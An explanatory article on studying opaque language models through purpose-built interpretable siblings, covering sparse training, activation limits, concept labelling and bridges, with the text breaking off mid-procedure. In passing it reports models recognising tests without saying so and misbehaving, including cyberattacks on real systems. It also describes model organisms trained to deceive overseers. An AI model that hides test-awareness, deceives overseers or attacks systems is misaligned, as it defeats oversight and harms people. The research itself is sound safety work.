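# Learning about opaque frontier models by studying purpose-built interpretable siblings

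## What an interpretable sibling is and what it is meant to show

An interpretable sibling is a neural network that a developer trains on the same or similar data as the model it deploys (the production model), but under constraints that make the sibling's inner workings easier to understand. The production model stays opaque. Researchers can follow the sibling's computation in some detail, and they hope that some of what they learn also holds for the production model. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer what a network computes from its internal parts. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models, so it is still unclear how much researchers can learn about a large model from a sibling.

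### What there is to read inside a model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It does this in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes on the results. These results are called activations, and the units that produce them are called neurons. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

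Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights, the order of the data, or both. Two runs that differ only in their seed can reach nearly the same loss with quite different weights, so there is little point in comparing two models weight by weight. No one chooses the final weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinarily trained model as a dense web of billions of connections, in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to perform many functions at once.

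Researchers try to understand a neural network by looking for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads. The paper defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

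Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relationships.

The leading explanation for neurons with unrelated meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by overlapping them. If a layer has one unit left for two features, "car" and "dog", each 1 when present and 0 when absent, the network can set the unit to car minus dog, so that +1 means a car and −1 means a dog. Later layers recover the car by keeping only positive values, and the dog by flipping the sign first. This fails when a picture contains both, because the unit is then 0, just as it is when neither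 is present. But if cars and dogs each appear independently in one picture in a hundred, both appear in only one in ten thousand. The network can therefore store an extra feature with few errors, and anyone who inspects the unit finds that it has two unrelated meanings.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that arrived at this arrangement. Each network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, like the car and the dog. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced out as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear which of the results generalise to real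 networks. Some sharing is still unavoidable wherever features outnumber neurons because, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Building a readable model instead of decoding an opaque one

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models that do not have it, decode it after training, or change the model somewhat so that decoding gets easier. Olah and colleagues had already hoped in 2020 that someone might train networks without polysemantic neurons. The 2022 paper added an early form of the sibling idea, which is that such a network could be useful even if it performed badly. Researchers who study superposition in ordinary models do not know what the true features are, so they have no answer key, and a model without superposition could supply one.

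*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far. The OpenAI team trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. On 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuit that could do each task was on average about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary dense model (one with almost all weights nonzero) of similar training loss.

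One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The team could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then carries the type to the end of the string.

Interpretability is a matter of degree. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated pipeline to look for plain descriptions of single weights in small models. Among the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, it found descriptions for up to 20–30% in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones. Most of the important weights in the sparse models were therefore still left without a description.

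Sparse weights are only one possible constraint. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes another way to build interpretability into training. It reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the models grew, up to 8 billion parameters. How good a sibling such a model would make depends on both how readable it is and how it relates to the production model.

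Researchers can also leave the production model unchanged and fit a second network to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses sparse features to imitate one component of the model. Unlike a sibling, both describe the production model itself, but the description may be partly an artefact of the tool. Gao and colleagues object that circuits built this way abstract away computations that nobody fully understands, so the circuits may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms. Elhage and colleagues add that nobody knows in advance how many features the dictionary needs. In a sibling, the readable parts are the ones that do the computing, but the sibling may not compute things the same way as the production model.

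A sibling also differs from a model organism of misalignment, which researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour, such as deceiving its overseers, so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic, compares such models to in vitro demonstrations. A sibling has no planted fault, so any misbehaviour comes from training that resembles the production model's, which is why it might be informative. The terminology is not settled. Gao and colleagues call their proposed series "interpretable model organisms", which is closer to the biologist's sense of a simple species that stands in for others.

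### The proposal

Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to deploy their sparse models, which are far too expensive to train and run for what they can do. They propose building a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and cataloguing the circuit motifs in them. Olah and colleagues use "motif" to mean an abstract pattern that recurs across many circuits. For example, one network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then merges the two. Researchers would use the catalogue as a guide to what to look for in frontier models, the most capable ones. Gao and colleagues also suggest using learned translations, called bridges, to connect a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of tasks such as deception or refusal.

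In a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Gao also expressed a broader hope that fully understanding one moderate-sized model would help develop a general theory of cognition (leogao, 2025). In a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao sets the nearer target of an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, from which researchers could learn how to build the next interpretable model.

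All of this depends on sparse and dense models sharing motifs, even when they differ greatly in size. Gao and colleagues write that this "seems plausible" but do not claim to have shown it, and OpenAI says in its summary that the findings are no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems. The older evidence is also thin. Olah and colleagues speculated that similar features and circuits form across different models, a claim they called universality. They had seen curve detectors in several vision networks but called their evidence anecdotal. Gao and colleagues also report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

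### From the sibling to the production model

The reasoning from one model to the other has a simple form.

1. The sibling has property P.
2. The sibling and the production model share certain causes or structure.
3. So the production model has P.

This is an argument from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows how widely such arguments vary in strength. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. He could list many similarities but had little reason to think that they make a planet habitable. Engineers have had a stronger basis for predicting stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through pipes, because the same equations govern both. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which are resemblances between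 two systems, from vertical relations, which are connections, often causal, between properties within one system. An argument about siblings needs both kinds, so it relies on the unstated premise that the features the two models share are what give the sibling P.

Gao and colleagues also studied a model that had to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. Its circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the team predicted that the model would get long nested lists wrong, and it did.

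Only experiments on the sibling can support the claim that it counts brackets by averaging. When Gao and colleagues removed everything outside their circuits, the model could still do the tasks, but when they removed the circuits, performance collapsed. A successful prediction about new inputs, like the one about long lists, is further support. These experiments, however thorough, give no information about any other model.

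A developer can easily establish that two models share causes, because it knows each model's data, architecture and training objective, but it has to measure whether they share structure. Gao and colleagues compared the loss of sparse and dense models token by token and found a strong correlation, similar to that between two dense models with different seeds. This is encouraging but indirect evidence of shared structure, since two models can have high loss on the same tokens simply because those tokens are hard to predict.

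Comparisons of the models' internals give more mixed results. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, further to make its attention sparse. On two standard tasks, the attention patterns that mattered in the sparse version matched those in the original to a limited extent, though reliably more than chance. Because the sparse version started out as the original model, there is less reason to expect a similar match from a sibling trained from scratch.

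Supporting the unstated premise takes experiments that change a suspected cause and check whether P changes with it, for instance by retraining with different seeds, data or levels of sparsity. Resemblance is the wrong kind of evidence for it. By design, a sibling has far fewer connections than the production model, and it usually has much less ability. There is no reason to expect a property that arises from either difference to carry over. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, at five levels of sparsity from dense to 90% sparse. Comparing models across such a range helps to separate the effects of the task from those of sparsity.

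### Four conclusions of different strength

At a minimum, a sibling can supply a hypothesis worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound with a structure like morphine's, made the tails of mice curl in a way previously seen only with morphine. This analogy led him to conjecture that meperidine might also be a narcotic, and trials on animals and then people showed that it relieves pain. Similarly, a readable bracket-counting circuit can give researchers a specific mechanism to look for in a dense model, among countless possible ones. If the guess is wrong, they lose only the time spent checking it.

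A warning that a failure is possible needs more evidence, because a developer may act on it before anyone has found the failure in the production model. If a sibling fails on long lists, then training of roughly this sort can produce that failure, and the developer has reason to test for it. Gao and colleagues found this failure by reading a circuit in a sibling, and long lists also misled dense models of similar capability. That was a real success, although the models were small and the failure trivial. A sibling's failure is stronger evidence the closer its training is to the production model's. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a similar scale for models with planted faults, where an unrealistic experiment proves only that a behaviour can exist, but a realistic one, in which developers actively try to avoid the failure, is evidence of how likely the failure is.

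A claim about mechanism is a claim about how the production model does something, for instance that it too counts brackets by averaging. The shared failure on long lists does not establish this, because a dense model might fail in the same way for some other reason. To support the claim, researchers have to find the corresponding parts in the dense model, change them, and see the behaviour change as the sibling's circuit would lead them to expect. Even then, whether two models appear to share a circuit depends partly on the researchers' choice of method, as the title of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* indicates.

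The strongest conclusion, and the one a developer would most like to reach, is that a particular failure is absent, for example that nothing in the production model would make it deceive its users. Elhage and colleagues argue that listing all of a model's features is a promising way to support such a claim, since only a complete list lets anyone say that certain circuits do not exist. A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that people can establish this even for a single model, because they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could invalidate their answer.

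Even a complete list of a sibling's features could omit things that only the production model has learned. The constraint that makes the sibling readable may widen this gap. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a penalty on activations easily removed superposition, and they interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition because they seldom collide with one another. A tendency that appears once in a million conversations would be such a feature. The production model could have room for it while the sibling had dropped it, so its absence from the sibling would be no evidence that the production model lacks it.

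## Deciding whether to train a sibling, and which kind

A sibling is worth training only if a developer can learn something from it that they can't learn from the production model. Findings from the production model apply directly to the deployed system, so researchers don't have to show that they transfer. The tools for studying the production model have also improved since Gao and colleagues proposed their series of interpretable models in late 2025.

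### Studying the production model directly

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates activations into ordinary English. The tool consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations at one layer for a single token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor predicts the original activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important lowers the reward. Both models are first trained on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. After this warm-up, the descriptions account for about 30–40% of the variation in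 the activations, rising to 60–80% after full training.

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to malformed training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. Using the tool, the team also found cases in which the model represented a conversation as a test without saying so. These cases were more common in test transcripts than in real traffic, and became less common when the team made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the readings were sound.

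The training doesn't force the descriptions to be true, and some are false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the text never mentions. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check them by other means. In one check, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with the word "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. Researchers can thus use the tool to learn a good deal about what a model represents at some point in a text, but much less about the steps by which the model got there, which a sibling should make easy to follow.

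Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand every step of a model's computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this used to be the main goal of Anthropic's team, which now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems. Another is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

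Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems, using proxy tasks (testable stand-ins for the real problem) to measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda ties these tasks to safety problems in today's models.

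These decisions reflect priorities, not evidence that siblings fail. They do suggest that it is fair to ask a sibling project to name in advance a question about the production model that the sibling should answer better than direct study would. A good candidate is "What steps does a model of this kind go through when deciding whether to refuse a request?" A poor one is "Why did the model do this last week?", because the developer already has the model and the transcript and cannot wait months for a new training run.

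### Whether ordinary models are already readable

The case for siblings also assumes that ordinary networks are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who worked on *Zoom In*, no longer believes this. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

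Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, the vision network that supplied the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and interpreted this as superposition, in which the car feature was stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

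InceptionV1's last layer had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, the neurons covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Under superposition, they would be expected to combine unrelated concepts instead.

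If Cammarata is right, much of the field mistook the faults of one early vision model for a general fact about how networks learn. Studying a sibling could mislead researchers in the same way, since they would again be generalising from one convenient network, and a sibling's constraint is a far bigger departure from normal training than anything peculiar to InceptionV1. However, the improved InceptionV1 is itself close to an interpretable sibling, since it has the same data and size as the original and is much easier to read. A developer might therefore gain some readability with little effort by choosing among ordinary architectures before trying a severe constraint.

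The evidence from language models is newer and concerns neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When the Goodfire team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. A second AI model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell texts that made it fire from random texts with 95% accuracy, though using random texts makes the test fairly easy. In a harder test, the team simulated each neuron's strong activations from its description alone. Of the damage from switching the neuron off that any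 simulation could have repaired, this repaired 73%.

Other groups have reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and used them to trace circuits without training a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their follow-up, *Returning to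 the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, shows that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Media Monitor* reports two sceptics of this case. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theoretical approaches to AI safety, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. His figure and the 90% figure may measure different things, just as a person can know the main use of most words in a language and still be unable to follow a legal contract.

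*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), is the most detailed reply so far and illustrates this gap with tests of 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, as Goodfire's view would suggest. But the number kept rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Even if every neuron had a clear label, fully explaining one prediction by the larger Gemma model would require working out how more than a quarter of a million of them combine. These counts do not bear on the 90% figure itself, which the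 group plans to test separately.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem that matters more for safety. How readable a neuron looks depends on the texts that researchers show to the model, and the post asks what happens with gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. Developers worry most about unusual inputs of this kind. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail on them.

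Even if each neuron were easy to interpret, we would still need to understand the connections between them. Neurons pass their results on through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks superposition would cause too much interference among neurons, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If so, the neurons are readable, but their outputs overlap in the residual stream, which makes it hard to tell which neuron is responding to which. This would be a good reason to train a sibling with sparse weights, which limit how many channels of the residual stream each neuron can read from or write to.

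It makes sense for a developer to examine its own model's neurons first, since this takes little effort. Doing so shows which neurons are hard to describe and which routes between neurons nobody can trace, so the developer has specific things to explain by studying a sibling.

### Training with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues start from an ordinary transformer similar to GPT-2 and change what happens at each training step.

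1. The model predicts tokens in a batch of Python code, and the training program computes a gradient for every weight, meaning how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
2. AdamW, a standard optimiser, uses the current and past gradients to adjust every weight.
3. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the entries that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to exactly zero. It keeps the same fraction in every matrix.
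4. That fraction starts at 100% and falls over the course of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 weight in 1,000.

A weight that the program sets to zero can become nonzero again. The optimiser still tracks its gradient, and if the next update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight, it replaces that weight. The set of connections can therefore keep changing, and the slow schedule allows time for useful ones to emerge before most are removed. The rule applies to all weights, including those that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The team also sets a milder limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

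The number of nonzero weights and the width of the network are separate choices. A matrix that connects 10,000 inputs to 10,000 neurons has 100 million entries. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, each neuron has 10 connections on average. Doubling both the inputs and the neurons while keeping the same 100,000 nonzero weights lowers the average to 5. The wider network is easier to read and has more ways of placing its connections. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model in this way improved both capability and interpretability. When they held the total size fixed and only made the weights sparser, interpretability improved but capability fell.

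The drawback of sparse weights is that training takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model, according to Gao and colleagues. The zeros save little work, because the training program still computes gradients for the weights it is about to delete, and AI chips are fastest at multiplying dense matrices. If a developer spent a tenth of its production model's training compute on a sparse sibling, and the ratio held at that scale, the sibling would be about as capable as a dense model trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the production model's compute. That would put it several generations behind the production model.

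### Training with sparse activations

A cheaper option is to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, do this with one change to the MLP:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Here x is the list of numbers that reaches the MLP for one token. Multiplying it by the matrix V_in gives one number per neuron. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining neuron adds its own fixed column of V_out, scaled by its number, so the output is a sum of at most K known pieces. With many neurons and a small K, a neuron has to specialise, because it affects the output only when its number is among the K largest out of thousands.

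The models are small, with five layers and 256 numbers representing each token, and they learn from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The team trained 35 of them, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings of K, including no limit. Each layer has 256 × M neurons, where the width multiplier M ranges from 1 to 64. All 35 models shared the same seed and data order, so differences between them should come from M and K. With only one seed, however, the grid cannot show how much the results would vary between runs.

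Korznikov and colleagues chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8 for the rest of their work. It has 8,192 neurons per layer, at most 8 of which are active for any token. At M = 64 and the same K, 22.9% of the neurons almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the chosen model.

A score called AutoInterp measured readability. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini read the texts that activated the neuron most and wrote a description. It then used only that description to sort 20 new texts into 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

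| Model | Width multiplier M | AutoInterp score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, K = 8 | 32 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 32 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 4 | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrowest | 1 | 0.565 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model of equal loss, and its margin above guessing is about three and a half times as large. Comparison with the dense model of equal width shows that extra neurons alone help a little, but most of the gain comes from the limit on activity. The score measures only whether a short description predicts when a neuron fires, not what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

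The grid also gives an estimate of what sparsity costs. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the final loss L with the formula

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls when the network gets wider (larger M) or more neurons can fire (larger K). Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03, a rise of roughly 3%. To cancel this rise, the network must be wider by a factor m where m^0.038 = 8^0.015, which makes m about 2.3. The exponents are uncertain, and the ends of their confidence intervals give values of m from about 1.9 to 3.

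The figure of 2.3 comes from comparing two sparse models. The increase over a dense model is larger, since the dense model with the same loss had M = 4 and the sparse one had M = 32, or eight times as many neurons. That still looks small next to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. Korznikov and colleagues are hopeful about scaling because mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute. But the two approaches don't give the same result, since TopK makes the MLP neurons readable but leaves attention and all the weights as dense as before. Nobody has shown that the fitted formula holds outside five-layer models of children's stories.

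### How a constraint can hide what it seems to remove

The exact zeros in TopK are a response to an earlier design, the softmax linear unit, which Elhage and others at Anthropic introduced in 2022. This unit multiplies each activation by its share in a softmax, a formula that gives most of the weight to the largest values. If two neurons have activations of 4 and 1, their shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the unit outputs about 3.8 and 0.05, nearly removing the weaker signal. On inspection, each neuron then seems to respond to fewer things.

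The weak signal is still there, though, and a later layer can scale it back up. According to Korznikov and colleagues, the unit's inventors recognised that lower activity can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them. A sibling with this flaw would be worse than an opaque model in one respect, because researchers would mistakenly think they had interpreted all of it.

TopK prevents this, because a neuron outside the top K contributes nothing. But the network could still spread a feature thinly over several neurons, carry it in the attention layers, or never learn it. An average score over randomly chosen neurons wouldn't reveal any of this. A developer can get some warning by training a dense model to the same overall loss and listing the tokens that the sibling predicts much worse than the dense model does. If these tokens cluster around one subject or type of text, the constraint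 has probably weakened the sibling in that area.

### Training on labelled concepts

Sparse training leaves people to work out afterwards what each unit means. A developer can instead decide this before training, by drawing up a list of concepts, labelling text to show where each one occurs, and assigning each concept a unit in the model. Training then penalises the model for wrong predictions and for concept units that disagree with the labels. If the model has to predict the next token from its concept units, anyone can read off which concepts contributed to a prediction, and can raise or lower one of them to see what changes. Guide Labs has used labelled concepts to train a model with 8 billion parameters, far more than the sparse models above have.

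A sibling with labelled concepts has advantages for a developer who knows in advance what to ask, such as whether a model relies on a user's gender. It is less suited to finding surprises. People can only label concepts they have thought of, so the model also needs some unlabelled capacity to predict text well, and an unexpected tendency would most likely end up there. A labelled unit can also carry information that its label doesn't describe. For example, if a unit labelled for medical text fires slightly more strongly when the text is also about money, later layers can use the difference, and anyone who trusts the label will miss it.

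Concepts chosen by the developer are also a problem when the aim is to learn about another model, because finding them in the sibling is no evidence that the production model uses them. A sparse sibling learns its concepts from the data, as the production model did, so any overlap between the two models is more informative.

### Choices to record before training

Whatever the constraint, a few decisions determine what anyone can later conclude from the sibling, and some are impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

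The sibling should be trained on the same data as the production model, including the examples of prompts and answers that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages because of a fault in pairs of this kind. A sibling trained only on web pages or code would have lacked the data that caused this, however readable it was. If the sibling is too small to use all the data, the developer should record how it sampled the data, because a random sample contains fewer examples of rare material that the production model may have had enough of to learn.

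Both models should also use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model reads "unhappy" as a single token and the other as "un" and "happy", their activations don't line up position by position, and their losses per token measure different things. Data order matters less, but keeping it the same takes no extra work if the developer has logged it. Korznikov and colleagues used the same data order for all 35 of their models, which removed one possible explanation for any difference between them.

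Whether to match models on loss or size depends on the question. Two models with the same loss are about equally good at the task, so a difference in readability doesn't just reflect a difference in skill. Gao and colleagues compared circuits in models matched on loss. Models of the same size have equal room for features, so comparing them isolates how the constraint affects the use of that room. Korznikov and colleagues reported both comparisons, and each ruled out a different explanation. Size needs particular care in any comparison that counts neurons, because the number in use rose steeply across the Gemma 3 family.

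A sibling will rarely match a frontier production model in either respect. The developer can train a third model as a control, a dense one that uses the sibling's data and loss. Differences between the sibling and the control come mainly from the constraint, and differences between the control and the production model come mainly from scale. Without the control, the developer can't separate these two effects. Training it also takes relatively little compute, because on Gao and colleagues' figures a dense model as capable as a weight-sparse sibling needs only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sibling's compute.

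The record should also include the remaining capability gap, both as a difference in loss on the same held-out text and as a list of things only the production model can do. The list matters more, because a model cannot show a failure that depends on an ability it lacks. For example, one of Lindsey's main reasons for looking inside models is reasoning that they never write down. This reasoning worries Anthropic most in its newest and strongest systems, and a sibling at the level of GPT-2 would have very little of it to study.

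## Tying the sibling to the production model

A sibling can share the production model's data and tokenizer, reach a similar loss, and still work differently inside. Both models may learn to close quotation marks correctly, but one may identify the type of mark in its second layer and the other in its fifth, or they may use unrelated mechanisms. A researcher who finds a circuit in such a sibling has to search the production model for a matching one, which may not exist.

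A developer can instead train the sibling to match the production model's computation layer by layer, as Gao and colleagues did in a preliminary experiment with bridges. Researchers can then change something in the sibling and see what the corresponding change does to the dense model. But because training forced the resemblance, it is no longer evidence that models tend to converge on the same solution. If two models that share only their data both count brackets by averaging, other models trained on that data may well do so too. If a sibling does so because it was trained to copy one dense model, the finding is about that model alone. Siblings that share only data are better suited to cataloguing common motifs, and tied siblings to supporting claims about one deployed system.

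### How a bridge works

A bridge consists of two learned maps between the residual streams of the two models, one in each direction. Gao and colleagues put a bridge before every attention block and every MLP block, so a pair of four-layer models has eight. At bridge i, the encoder f translates dense activations into sparse ones, and the decoder g translates sparse activations into dense ones:

f_i(h_dense) = AbsTopK(E_i · h_dense)

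g_i(h_sparse) = G_i · h_sparse

Here h_dense and h_sparse are the two models' activations at the same point, and E_i and G_i are learned matrices. AbsTopK works like TopK but keeps the k numbers furthest from zero. With k = 2, it turns (0.1, −3, 0.4, 2) into (0, −3, 0, 2). Gao and colleagues note that a bridge has the same form as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sibling's own channels. An ordinary autoencoder's features only have to help reconstruct activations, but the sibling's channels also have to be useful to its later layers.

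Training starts from an existing dense model and adjusts the sparse model and the bridges together, so as to lower four quantities.

1. The sparse model's ordinary training loss, which keeps it a working language model.
2. The translation error at every bridge, in both directions: the error of f_i(h_dense) as a prediction of h_sparse, plus the error of g_i(h_sparse) as a prediction of h_dense. Each is a squared error divided by the size of the target, so that layers with large activations don't dominate.
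3. The divergence of hybrid passes that start in the dense model and finish in the sparse one: KL(y_dense, S_i(f_i(h_dense))), summed over the bridges. S_i stands for the rest of the sparse model after bridge i, and y_dense for the dense model's own prediction.
4. The divergence of hybrid passes that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one: KL(y_dense, D_i(g_i(h_sparse))), where D_i is the rest of the dense model.

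KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. In one hybrid pass, the dense model processes a text through its first two blocks, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model does the rest. Training penalises any difference between the resulting predictions and those the dense model would have made by itself. Either model must be able to take over from the other at each bridge, so the sibling's computation has to stay aligned with the dense model's.

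Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense blocks would reproduce the dense model's predictions. Eight blocks allow 2^8 = 256 mixtures, and the number doubles with each additional block, so Gao and colleagues train only on mixtures that switch from one model to the other only once.

The hybrid passes matter because a small part of an activation can decide the next token while a much larger part has no effect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of loss on 7-billion-parameter models in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version further trained to reason at length. They trained a small sparse network, called an adapter, alongside each MLP of the original model to add whatever the reasoning training had changed. Without the hybrid loss, the activations still matched closely, but the predictions diverged much more when they swapped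 adapter layers into part of the reasoning model.

Even a good bridge constrains only what passes between blocks. Inside a block, the sibling can compute the same output from the same input by different steps than the production model. Each block does only a small part of the total computation, so matching the models between blocks leaves less room for such differences than matching only their final outputs. More complex blocks in a larger model would leave more room.

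### Carrying an edit across

Gao and colleagues tested their bridges by editing one channel of the sibling and applying the translated edit to the dense model.

1. They chose a channel and two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the type of quotation mark that opens a string.
2. At every token, they subtracted the channel's activation on the prompt in use from its activation on the alternative prompt.
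3. They multiplied this difference by the channel's row of the bridge, rescaled because activations in the two models differ in typical size. This gave a change to the dense model's activations at each token.
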